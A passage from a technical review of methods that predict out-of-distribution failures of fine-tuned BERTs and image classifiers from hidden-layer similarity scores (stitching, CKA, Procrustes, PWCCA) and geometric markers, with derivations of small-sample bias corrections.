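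The two basins may also be specific to BERT and the usual way of fine-tuning it. RoBERTa, a model with the same design but longer pretraining, did better on the overlap pairs and showed no clear clusters. The clusters in BERT mostly disappeared when the team trained the classifier on top before the rest of the network.

### Joining one model's early layers to another's late layers

Loss basins describe whole networks, so they can't show where in the network two models differ. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for these differences in the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. They compared each pair of models one hidden layer at a time, using only MNLI data. Of the 190 pairs, 45 were within the best group, 45 were within the worst group and 100 were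 mixed.

One of their two methods was model stitching, which means joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of another and measuring how well the result performs. Write f≤ₗ for the first l layers of model f, and g>ₗ for the layers of model g that come after layer l. For an input x, the stitched model computes

s(x) = g>ₗ(φ(f≤ₗ(x))),

where φ converts the representation from f into a form that g can use. The stitching penalty is the accuracy lost by joining the models. If g can use f's representation as well as its own, the penalty is zero.

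Researchers often have to train φ, because the units of two networks don't usually correspond. Brown and colleagues could instead use the identity map, φ(h) = h, which leaves the representation unchanged, because all their models came from the same BERT and unit 7 in one still matched unit 7 in another. Juneja and colleagues had already checked this with an algorithm that searches for the best reordering of a network's units, and it left the units in their original order.

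The identity map needs no training data and avoids a problem with trained maps. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) shows that training φ to make the stitched model perform well can make some layers appear more similar to a given layer than that layer does to itself. This is probably because φ learns to produce representations that improve the second model's answers but are unlike any that model normally receives.

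When Brown and colleagues joined the models at an early layer, the stitched model lost almost no accuracy on MNLI, whichever groups the two models came from. Once the first model supplied more than about 75% of the layers, or nine of BERT's twelve, joining a model from the best group to one from the worst reduced accuracy significantly, while joining two models from the same group still barely reduced it. The two groups' representations were therefore incompatible only near the end of the network.

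### Centred kernel alignment

The team's other method was centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similar two layers' representations of the same inputs are. Unlike stitching, it needs no labels. Let H and H′ be the tables of representations from the two layers, with matching rows, and subtract from each column its own mean. Then

CKA(H, H′) = ‖HᵀH′‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ · ‖H′ᵀH′‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. HᵀH′ has one entry for each pairing of a unit in the first layer with a unit in the second. An entry is far from zero if the two units tend to rise and fall together, or in opposition, across the inputs. The denominator rescales the result so that a layer compared with itself scores 1.

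It is easier to see what CKA measures if we write the same formula in terms of inputs instead of units. Let K = HHᵀ and K′ = H′H′ᵀ. The entry Kᵢⱼ is large if the first layer represents inputs i and j similarly, and K′ᵢⱼ does the same for the second layer. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ K′ᵢⱼ²).

The score is high when the same inputs resemble each other in both layers. Reordering the columns of H leaves K unchanged, so the units need not correspond, and the layers can have different widths. For example, suppose each layer has a single unit and the first produces −1, 0 and 1 for three inputs. A second layer that produces −2, 0 and 2 has a CKA of 1 with the first, because only the scale differs. If the second layer instead produces −1, 1 and 0, the CKA is 0.25.

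Brown and colleagues calculated CKA from about 1,000 MNLI sentence pairs. It did not distinguish the groups in the early layers. In the late layers, where the stitching penalties also appeared, models from different groups were less similar than models from the same group. The paper's main text confusingly reports higher CKA values between groups than within them. This fits the rest of the paper only if the values measure dissimilarity, and the appendix confirms that the groups' representations diverge in the late layers.

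They also combined the scores from all the layers into a single distance between two models,

distance = √(Σₗ arccos(CKAₗ)²),

where CKAₗ is the score at layer l. The arccosine turns a perfect score of 1 into a distance of 0, and lower scores into larger distances. By this measure, the ten best and ten worst models formed two distinct clusters.

The clusters are good evidence that the groups differ internally, but this evidence has two weaknesses besides the wider doubts about CKA's reliability. Each of the 20 models appears in 19 of the 190 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and confidence intervals based on them may be too narrow. The team also left out the 80 models in the middle, which would have been the hardest to sort.

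Another concern is that the CKA scores may partly reflect how the models represent blank tokens. Brown and colleagues gave each token, a word or piece of a word, its own row in the tables, and padded every sentence pair with blank tokens to a length of 512. Most MNLI pairs are far shorter, and the paper describes no step that removes the padding. The padding would not affect the stitching result, which depends on the models' answers.

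### Early layers that both groups need

Brown and colleagues conclude that all the models learn generally useful features in their early layers, and that only the final layers determine whether a model relies on word overlap or on grammar. Fine-tuning itself may explain part of this pattern. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, found that it mostly changes BERT's top layers, and that MNLI in particular seems to involve shallow changes. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) also reports that the lower layers barely change. Two models fine-tuned from the same BERT will therefore have similar early layers whatever they learn. This does not explain why the late layers differ more between the groups than within them, so the main finding stands. But it does mean we shouldn't expect failures to show up late in networks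 trained from scratch.

The early layers can also matter a great deal without differing between the groups. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) studied the same kind of failure by removing parts of a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI. Most of these parts were attention heads, which control how much each word's representation draws on the other words. The team first made 12 reduced versions of the network, each missing half of its parts. All 12 came within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% on HANS pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Models that agree on one test and disagree on another can therefore come from a single trained network.

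Nine heads appeared in every reduced version, including much smaller ones that failed on almost all the HANS pairs. Four of the nine attend to words that occur in both sentences, which is the information the overlap shortcut uses. When the team removed three of the nine, from layers 2, 3 and 4, accuracy on the pairs with subject and object swapped fell from 86.7% to 3.6%, so the removal did not cure the model of the shortcut. Accuracy on MNLI fell by only 2.9 points.

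Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model first learns simple features such as word overlap, and later adds heads that build on them to take account of grammar. This fits the finding that failing and performing models diverge late, but it changes how to interpret that finding, because a comparison between models picks out the parts that differ and can miss early parts that both groups have and that correct answers depend on. Such a comparison may be enough to detect a failing model, but it would be a poor guide to repairing one.

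### What the comparison cost

Brown and colleagues' comparison uses only MNLI data, which they present as an advantage. It took about 1,000 unlabelled sentence pairs for CKA and some labelled pairs for stitching. But they used HANS to choose the 20 models, so the full procedure also required the 5,000 non-entailed overlap pairs, the earlier insight that overlap might be a problem, and 100 fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning also takes computing time. Juneja and colleagues used about 500 GPU hours to fine-tune 100 BERTs for the question-matching task, and another 114 for each full set of pairwise loss comparisons.

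Running a 101st fine-tuned BERT on HANS, which is public, would be easier and more accurate than measuring its distance from the 20 known models to see which group it is closer to.

Even without HANS, anyone who suspected the overlap shortcut could test for it with very few examples. Suppose that one model gets 50% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right and another gets 10%, which is roughly the contrast between the two ends of the range. Give each model 20 pairs chosen at random, and call it a failing model if it gets five or fewer right. The probability of misjudging the better model is

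P(X ≤ 5) = Σₖ₌₀⁵ C(20, k) · 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.021,

and the probability of misjudging the worse one is about 0.011. So 20 handwritten sentence pairs could do the job of the 1,000 MNLI pairs and the 20 reference models. Comparing hidden layers saves effort only if nobody can write those 20 pairs, either because nobody has guessed the weakness or because examples from the new domain are out of reach.

A method can reveal an unsuspected weakness only if it finds the groups of models before anyone tests for that weakness. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to cluster the models automatically using stitching or CKA. Juneja and colleagues had already clustered them using their weights and loss. Their approach would require less testing, although it doesn't use hidden layers. Someone would still have to work out how the groups differ, but could start by testing a few models from each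 group instead of all 100.

Later work went further with hidden layers, but in much smaller networks. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks on strings of brackets that fitted two different rules. Using only attention patterns on familiar strings, they could predict which rule a network would follow on new ones. They had designed the task and knew both rules in advance, so they knew what kind of pattern to look for. The fairer test with BERT would be to cluster all 100 models by their late layers before looking at their HANS scores. The models are public, so this would need no new fine-tuning.

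## Whether similarity scores track failure, and how many inputs they need

Brown and colleagues compared only the ten best and ten worst of the 100 BERTs, so their results don't show whether distances between hidden layers also track performance among the 80 in between. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) had already tested this on all 100 models. CKA and other similarity scores often give different results about which layers are alike, and researchers had mostly chosen between them by intuition. Ding and colleagues proposed that a good score should respond to differences that change a model's behaviour (sensitivity) and not to differences that don't (specificity).

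### Procrustes distance and canonical correlation

They turned CKA into a distance by taking 1 − CKA, and compared it with two older approaches. For the orthogonal Procrustes distance, one subtracts the column means from the tables H and H′, divides each table by its Frobenius norm, and then rotates one table to match the other as closely as possible. The distance is whatever mismatch remains:

distance = min over R of ‖H − H′R‖² = ‖H‖² + ‖H′‖² − 2‖HᵀH′‖\*.

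R can be any rotation or reflection, and ‖·‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a table's singular values. The singular values measure how strong the table is along each of its independent directions. The rescaling makes ‖H‖² and ‖H′‖² both equal to 1, so the distance ranges from 0 to 2.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in each of two layers so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Ding and colleagues focused on projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight in the average to the sums that account for more of a layer's activity.

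The measures differ in how much weight they give to weak directions. Suppose a layer's representations vary along two directions, with singular values of 10 and 3, and a second layer is identical except that it lacks the weaker direction. Then 1 − CKA is only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the Procrustes distance is 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 2. CKA depends on fourth powers of the singular values, so the strongest directions dominate the score. Ordinary CCA has the opposite problem. It can count a very weak direction as much as a strong one, because stretching or shrinking a direction doesn't change its correlations.

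Ding and colleagues found both problems in BERT. They deleted the last layer's principal components, the independent directions along which its representations vary, starting with the weakest. They then checked when the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two BERTs pretrained from different seeds. This happened after they had deleted about 55% of the components for PWCCA, 85% for Procrustes and only after 97% for CKA. With 97% deleted, a linear probe's accuracy at classifying sentences as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

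PWCCA did badly on specificity. The PWCCA distance between the seventh layers of two BERTs with different seeds was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

### Ranking the 100 BERTs

To measure how sensitive a similarity score is to out-of-distribution accuracy, Ding and colleagues took the model with the highest accuracy as a reference. For every other model, they computed the distance between its hidden layers and the reference's on familiar inputs, and the gap between the two models' accuracies on out-of-distribution data. They then checked whether ranking the models by distance gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy gap.

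They used two rank correlations. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation between the ranks in the two lists. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of models that the lists put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, the lists agree on a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs. Because A is the best model, this is also the fraction of pairs in which the distance correctly identifies the worse model.

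For the 100 BERTs, the familiar inputs were MNLI sentences and the new data were the non-entailed overlap pairs from HANS. Averaged over the 12 layers, Spearman's ρ was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA, so the MNLI sentences contain usable information about performance on HANS. Based on Kendall's τ, PWCCA would identify the worse of two models about 71% of the time, Procrustes 70% and CKA 66%.

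Testing each model on eight labelled overlap pairs would work as well. If two models get 34% and 22% of such pairs right, roughly a typical gap for this group, this test picks the better one 70% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. Ding and colleagues also needed HANS to find the reference model. They warn that a poor model makes a worse reference because it may differ more from other poor models than from good ones.

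The choice of layer also matters. CKA's correlation with HANS accuracy was 0.66 at layer 7 but only 0.19 at layer 12, where Procrustes still reached 0.47 and PWCCA 0.57. Brown and colleagues nonetheless found that the best and worst models diverge in the late layers. CKA may separate these two extremes there without ranking the models between them correctly. An auditor without HANS examples could not have known to use layer 7.

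### Models that differ from the start

The 100 BERTs share a starting point, which makes their layers unusually easy to compare. Ding and colleagues therefore built a harder test from a smaller, eight-layer BERT. They combined ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds to get another 100 models, and tested them on two sets of difficult sentence pairs, one involving antonyms and one involving numbers.

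On the antonymy test, the average correlation was 0.24 for Procrustes, 0.23 for CKA and 0.20 for PWCCA. On the numerical test, none exceeded 0.12. With 100 independent models, unrelated rankings would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.10, but these models share pretraining seeds, so they are not independent.

The results for images were no better. Ding and colleagues trained 100 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and tested them on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. The average correlation was 0.06 for both Procrustes and CKA. For changes in contrast, the Procrustes correlation was −0.23, so models further from the best one tended to do slightly better.

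The success on HANS did not carry over to models that had less in common. Ding and colleagues suggest that these models' accuracies may have varied too little, compared with the wide range on HANS. It may also be harder to pick out the relevant differences when both pretraining and fine-tuning vary.

### Combining the layers into one score

*From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026) reports the best result so far on the harder language test. Its method, AD-CKA, compares whole networks instead of single layers. "AD" stands for alternating diffusion, a technique for combining several views of the same data.

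It starts from each layer's table K of similarities between inputs, and turns it into a table of probabilities,

Pᵢⱼ = 1/n + αKᵢⱼ,

where n is the number of inputs and α is as large as possible without making any entry negative. Each row of P adds up to 1, so Pᵢⱼ can serve as the probability of jumping from input i to input j, and jumps between similar inputs are more likely. Multiplying the tables from all L layers gives a random walk that takes one step in each layer. AD-CKA is the CKA score between the two networks' combined tables.

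The rows and columns of each K add up to zero, so most terms in the product vanish:

P_L ⋯ P₂P₁ = J + (α_L ⋯ α₂α₁) · K_L ⋯ K₂K₁,

where every entry of J is 1/n. CKA removes both the constant J and the overall scale, so the method really compares the products K_L ⋯ K₂K₁. This makes strong directions even more dominant. If one direction is ten times as strong as another in the K of each of eight layers, it is 10⁸ times as strong in the product. Ding and colleagues suggested that this kind of dominance was the reason CKA tracked out-of-distribution errors poorly, so AD-CKA's better results probably come from pooling the layers.

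The table gives Spearman's ρ for each out-of-distribution test. The figures for Procrustes, CKA and PWCCA are averages over single layers.

| Test | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA | AD-CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS overlap pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 | not reported |
| Antonymy | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Numerical | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.06 | not computed | not reported |

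Khandaita and Gerken's table lists the 0.41 as Kendall's τ and 0.29 as Spearman's ρ. These headings must be the wrong way round, because the figures for the older measures match those of Ding and colleagues only when the headings are swapped. With a τ of 0.29, AD-CKA would identify which of two models does worse on the antonymy test a little under 65% of the time, compared with 58% for CKA. This is a clear improvement, but still a weak basis for rejecting a model.

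The comparison also favours AD-CKA because it uses all eight layers at once, while the older measures' scores are averages that include their worst layers. On the antonymy test, PWCCA reached 0.35 at its best layer. On the numerical test, CKA reached 0.26 at its best layer, above AD-CKA's 0.20. However, choosing the best layer after seeing the results favours the older measures, and AD-CKA has the practical advantage of not requiring a choice of layer.

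Khandaita and Gerken also used ReSi, a benchmark for similarity measures that covers 14 network designs and seven datasets. For each combination, it has ten networks trained from different seeds, which make 45 pairs. One of its tests checks whether pairs whose networks are less similar also differ more in accuracy on familiar data, so it bears only indirectly on generalisation failures.

When the task was to classify a sentence's sentiment as positive or negative, AD-CKA had a correlation of 0.43 for BERT and 0.58 for SmolLM2, a larger language model. Ordinary CKA had −0.06 and 0.48, and the best of the 24 existing measures had 0.35 and 0.57. AD-CKA did worse than CKA on MNLI, with correlations of −0.09 for BERT and 0.02 for SmolLM2, compared with CKA's 0.18 and 0.22. It also did worse on the sentiment task for ALBERT, a relative of BERT, where it reached only 0.14 and CKA reached 0.66.

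The 45 pairs come from only ten networks, so they are not independent. Even if they were, the correlation between unrelated rankings would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so many of the differences may be noise. The layers used for AD-CKA also varied from test to test. For BERT, Khandaita and Gerken used five layers spread through the network to predict differences in accuracy, but only the last two to predict differences in individual outputs. An auditor would have to choose the layers without seeing the results.

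### Layers that stop changing on unfamiliar data

CKA can also compare the layers of one network with each other. This requires inputs from the new domain, but not their labels. Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys*, using networks that estimate from maps of a simulated universe how much matter it contains and how unevenly that matter is spread. The maps come from CAMELS, a large collection of simulations made with different programs. Two of these programs, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, produce noticeably different maps.

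One network was trained on IllustrisTNG maps of gas temperature. The team scored its estimates with R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always guessing the average. On IllustrisTNG maps, the network scored 0.99 for the amount of matter and 0.98 for the matter's unevenness. On SIMBA maps, the scores fell to 0.16 and −10.61, so the estimates of unevenness were far worse than guessing the average. Another network, trained on SIMBA maps of total mass, scored 0.99 and 0.98 on maps from both programs.

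The team passed 50 maps through each network and computed CKA for every pair of its layers. In the failing network, the layers differed on familiar maps but were much more alike on SIMBA maps, which means the representations hardly changed as the maps passed through the network. In the robust network, the pattern was about the same for both programs, and the last five layers remained clearly different from the first five.

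This warning sign would need little data, since the results held for any number of maps above about 16 to 32, and nobody has to know the right answers for the new maps. However, the evidence comes from only two networks, which were trained on different kinds of map from different programs. Gondhalekar and colleagues point out that the shift also appears to be smaller for the mass maps. Similar layers may therefore be a sign that the inputs are unusual, whether or not the network can handle them. A few extreme maps could also dominate CKA at every layer and produce the same pattern. A better test would compare several networks trained on the same temperature maps, including some networks that work on SIMBA and some that don't.

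### Why unrelated layers look alike on few inputs

To save data, CKA has to work with few inputs, but the standard formula is badly biased in that case. For example, CKA should be close to 0 for two unrelated layers, each with d independent units whose outputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. To see what happens with n inputs, we can work out the average size of each part of the formula, ignoring the small effect of subtracting the column means.

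Each diagonal entry Kᵢᵢ compares an input with itself. It is a sum of d squared numbers, so it averages d. An off-diagonal entry Kᵢⱼ compares two different inputs, and has mean 0 and variance d. The same is true of K′. In the numerator of CKA, the off-diagonal products cancel out on average and the n diagonal products remain:

Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ ≈ n · d · d = nd².

In the denominator, the n diagonal squares average d² + 2d each, and the n(n − 1) off-diagonal squares average d each:

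Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² ≈ n(d² + 2d) + n(n − 1)d = nd(n + d + 1).

The sum for K′ has the same size, so

CKA ≈ nd² / [nd(n + d + 1)] = d / (n + d + 1).

A BERT layer has 768 units. Two unrelated layers of that width would have a CKA score of about 0.88 on 100 inputs and 0.07 on 10,000. The score is high on 100 inputs because 100 random vectors in 768 dimensions are all nearly at right angles to each other. In both layers, every input is therefore similar to itself and hardly similar to any other, and this shared pattern raises the score.

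The bias also hides real differences. If the true similarity is s, the same calculation gives an uncorrected score of about s + (1 − s) · d/(n + d + 1). The table shows the result for layers of 768 units.

| Number of inputs | True CKA 0 | True CKA 0.5 | True CKA 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.91 |

With 100 inputs, a large difference between 0.5 and 0.9 shrinks to less than 0.05. The order stays the same, so the bias does less harm to a ranking of models with the same design than to the scores themselves. It is more serious when the layers have different widths. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a general formula, which for unrelated layers of d and d′ units is

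CKA ≈ √[ d/(n + d + 1) · d′/(n + d′ + 1) ].

On 1,000 inputs, a 768-unit layer would score 0.43 against an unrelated layer of the same width, but 0.57 against an unrelated layer of 3,072 units.

Murphy and colleagues also showed the problem with real data, by comparing image networks with the brain activity of people looking at the same pictures. They shuffled the brain recordings so that each one was paired with the wrong picture. Uncorrected CKA fell only slightly for one type of recording and not at all for another, which means that most of the apparent similarity had nothing to do with the pictures.

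Trained layers are usually less extreme than the Gaussian example, because their units are correlated. What matters is the effective dimension,

γ = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where the λ are the variances along the layer's principal components. Suppose one component of a 768-unit layer has a variance of 100 and the other 767 have a variance of 1. Then γ is about 70, and putting γ in place of d gives a chance score of 0.41 on 100 inputs instead of 0.88. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, likewise find that the chance level depends on effective dimension. This means that two networks of the same width can have different biases. If a failing model relies on fewer features than a performing one, its uncorrected scores may differ for that reason alone.

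### What the correction repairs

The bias comes from comparing inputs with themselves, so the remedy is to leave those comparisons out. Let K̃ be the table K with zeros on its diagonal, and write **1** for a column of n ones. The corrected numerator, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, is

U(K, K′) = [ tr(K̃K̃′) − 2 · **1**ᵀK̃K̃′**1** / (n − 2) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀK̃′**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) ] / (n(n − 3)).

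The trace, tr, adds up the products KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ for all pairs of different inputs. The other two terms correct for the fact that the layers' true means are unknown. Corrected CKA is then

U(K, K′) / √[ U(K, K) · U(K′, K′) ].

Unlike the standard score, the corrected score can be negative, and it averages about 0 for unrelated layers however few inputs there are. It is still slightly biased, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not unbiased, but Chun and colleagues found the bias to be small. In Murphy and colleagues' experiment, the corrected score was zero for the shuffled recordings.

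The correction needs no extra data, but it can't remove the random variation from a small sample. For the unrelated Gaussian layers, the corrected score has a standard deviation of only about √2/n, or 0.014 for 100 inputs. So 100 inputs are plenty to tell whether two layers have anything in common.

Models fine-tuned from the same network have a lot in common, so the useful question is whether one pair is slightly more similar than another. Answering it takes far more inputs than detecting similarity at all. In the simplest case, each layer has one unit and the two units have a correlation of 0.9, so the CKA is 0.81. The standard deviation of the CKA estimate is then about 0.034 with 100 inputs and 0.0034 with 10,000. Distinguishing a score of 0.81 from one of 0.80 with reasonable confidence would take roughly 10,000 inputs if the two estimates were independent. Using the same inputs for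 both would cancel some of the noise.

The correction also assumes that the researcher records the whole layer. Chun and colleagues show that recording only some of the units makes the corrected score too low. For two separate samples of Q units from populations with effective dimension γ, the score is multiplied by about 1/(1 + (γ − 1)/Q), so perfectly matching populations with γ = 300 and Q = 200 would score 0.40. This is mainly a problem in neuroscience, where nobody can record every neuron, but it could also affect someone who drops units from a large network to save memory.

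The astronomy study used only 50 maps, so it matters whether its results came from the corrected or uncorrected version of CKA. Gondhalekar and colleagues print the uncorrected formula, but say they closely followed an earlier implementation, which Chun and colleagues list as using the corrected one. The astronomy results also didn't change with the number of maps, which fits the corrected version, since uncorrected scores tend to fall as the sample grows.

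Switching to Procrustes does not avoid the problem. With few inputs and many units, there is nearly always a rotation that makes two unrelated tables match well. In *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) show that the usual estimate makes different layers look too similar, and that in the worst case halving the error takes four times as many inputs. They confirmed the bias on two ResNet-50s. They also developed a less biased estimator, but its results vary more from sample to sample. On recordings from groups of 40 neurons in the mouse brain, its confidence intervals for similarity, which ranges from 0 to 1, covered almost the whole range with 400 images and narrowed to roughly 0.25 to 0.75 with about 2,800. Brain recordings are much noisier than network outputs, so an auditor should need fewer inputs.

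There is also a correction that works for any similarity score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the rows of one table many times and compute the score after each shuffle. They take a high percentile of the results as a threshold c, and replace the original score s with

max(s − c, 0) / (1 − c),

for scores whose maximum is 1. They apply the same procedure when researchers search all pairs of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, so the highest score will be inflated by chance even if each individual score is unbiased.

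This kind of correction can change the conclusion. Earlier work found that larger language models have representations more like those of vision models. Gröger and colleagues found that, after the correction, this trend largely disappeared for CKA but remained for a score based on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues reply that correcting the highest score over all layers can itself remove the trend. For one family of language models, this correction changed the correlation between model size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85, but the trend kept its original direction when they compared fixed layers.

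Shuffling shows whether two layers are more alike than unrelated ones, which nobody doubts for two BERTs fine-tuned from the same starting point. Drawing repeated samples of the inputs and checking whether the models keep the same order would be more useful for comparing a failing model with one that performs well.

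## Predicting failure from familiar data alone in image classifiers and small Transformers

Judging a model by a similarity score requires another model already known to be good. It would be more convenient to compute a number from a single model's hidden layers, using familiar data, and treat a low value as a warning. Finding out what the number predicts would still require measuring it in many models and testing them all on new data. Two teams have done this, one with image classifiers and one with very small Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most other language models.

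Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, call such a number a marker. They took the idea from medicine, where doctors linked cholesterol to heart disease well before anyone understood the biology. They trained image networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They then froze the networks and trained a linear probe on each one's last hidden layer to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, none of which appear in CIFAR-10. The goal was to predict each probe's accuracy on test images from the markers.

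Here the network fails if its last hidden layer has lost the information that a probe needs to tell the new classes apart. The network itself never has to classify the new images, so this failure differs from mistaking a cow on a beach for a camel.

### The shape of a class

In the last hidden layer, the representations of all the cat photographs form a cloud of points, and so do those of the dogs and the trucks. One way to measure how easily a linear classifier can separate these clouds is to project them onto a random space with fewer dimensions. With too few dimensions, the projected clouds overlap. N_crit is the smallest number of dimensions at which they stay separable at least half the time, so a low N_crit means the classes are easy to separate.

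A formula relates N_crit to the shape of the clouds:

N_crit = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + R⁻²)).

P is the number of classes. The effective dimension D is roughly the number of independent directions in which the members of a class vary, counting mainly the variation that matters for separating the classes. The effective radius R is the size of that variation relative to the class's centre. The effective utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a network compresses a class without making it easier to separate from the others. If every class collapsed to a single point, Ψ would approach 0.

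For example, with P = 10, D = 20, Ψ = 0.5 and R = 1,

N_crit = 10 · 20 / (0.5 · 2) = 200.

Halving D to 10 lowers N_crit to 100, so the classes become easier to separate. If Ψ also halves, to 0.25, N_crit returns to 200.

The formula holds automatically because of how the theory defines D, R and Ψ. To compute them, one draws many random directions and finds, for each direction, the point in each cloud that matters most for separating the classes. These anchor points play the same role as the examples nearest the boundary of an SVM. Let a be the average squared length of a random direction's projection onto the space that the anchor points span, which equals N_crit. Let b be the same average using only the anchor points' deviations from their class centres, and let c be a version of b that also allows for the centres. Then

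D = b/P, R² = c/(b − c) and Ψ = c/a.

So P · D = b and 1 + R⁻² = b/c, and the right-hand side of the formula reduces to a. The algebra doesn't show whether D, R or Ψ predicts performance on new classes, so we have to test that by experiment.

### Why easier classes can transfer worse

A network can separate its training classes well and still do badly on new ones. If it only has to tell cats from trucks, it can discard almost everything about a photograph except whether it shows fur or wheels. The cats then form a tight cloud with a low effective dimension, and so do the trucks. But a bicycle and a tractor would have nearly the same representation, because both have wheels, and no probe could separate them. A network that kept more of the differences between individual trucks would separate cats from trucks less easily but would probably handle the bicycle and the tractor better.

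Chou and colleagues found that, among networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, those with lower D and lower Ψ did worse on new classes. Lower D makes the familiar classes easier to separate, but lower Ψ makes them harder to separate, so these effects could offset each other in N_crit and leave no sign of the likely failure.

They suggest that low values mean a network relies on a small set of features and uses them inefficiently, as a network might if it depended on grass to recognise cows. This is plausible, but they did not test it by planting a spurious feature in any of their experiments, and they leave a rigorous connection to later work.

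The pattern holds only among trained networks. An untrained network generalises badly even though its effective dimension is very high, because training has not yet compressed its classes. A high effective dimension therefore suggests good generalisation only if the network has already learned its original task.

### Hundreds of networks trained on CIFAR-10

The team used nine convolutional architectures, standard designs that scan an image with small filters. They trained each one with every combination of four learning rates (the size of the adjustments in training), four levels of weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small) and three random seeds, for 48 runs. They used one training algorithm for all nine architectures and a second for five of them, so the full grid has 14 × 48 = 672 networks. All the networks they analysed exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images and scored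 between 88% and 95% on the CIFAR-10 test.

Chou and colleagues compared 18 markers, from plain test accuracy to the geometric measures. On their conference poster, they report how each marker correlates with accuracy on new classes, separately for 16 settings. Fourteen are the combinations of network and training algorithm, tested on CIFAR-100. The other two are a ResNet-18 and a VGG-19, an older image network, tested on shrunken ImageNet photographs. The table summarises eight of the markers.

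| Marker, measured on CIFAR-10 test images | Lowest correlation | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension D | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Effective utility Ψ | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Average distance within a class | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Share of active units | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Effective radius R | −0.93 | −0.33 | 0.38 |
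| Test accuracy | −0.96 | −0.11 | 0.76 |

The effective dimension did best. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.85 means the marker correctly identifies the better of two networks about 82% of the time. The similarity scores were right 66% to 71% of the time on the 100 BERTs, though on a different kind of task.

An auditor could not use test accuracy alone to predict how well a network would do on new classes, because the correlation between the two changed sign from one network to another. For the VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 it was −0.96, so the networks that did best on CIFAR-10 did worst on new classes. For a ResNet-18 trained with the second algorithm it was 0.76.

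Some much simpler markers also did well. The participation ratio is the quantity γ from the discussion of CKA, computed within each class, and it doesn't account for whether variation affects the separation of classes. It nearly matched the effective dimension in most settings but fell to 0.24 and 0.20 in two of them. Even the average distance between two members of the same class correlated positively every time. The markers from the more elaborate theory have the advantage that they never failed badly.

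Chou and colleagues needed only 50 images per class to compute the markers, or 500 in all for CIFAR-10, and compared the classes two at a time. The images need class labels but don't have to be held out from training, since the markers worked about as well on the training images.

A more serious concern is that looking inside the network may be unnecessary. The networks in each setting differed mainly in learning rate and weight decay, which anyone who trains a network already knows. Those two values might predict accuracy on new classes just as well, but neither was among the 18 markers.

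The markers also failed when the team tested the networks on a more familiar kind of shift, CIFAR-10 images corrupted by noise, fog or altered brightness. Test accuracy was the strongest predictor there, although not a fully reliable one. The classes stay the same in this kind of shift, so a network may lose little by discarding information it doesn't need to recognise them. Ding and colleagues' similarity scores had also failed on such images. A marker that predicts one type of generalisation failure may therefore not predict another.

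### Choosing between two sets of ImageNet weights

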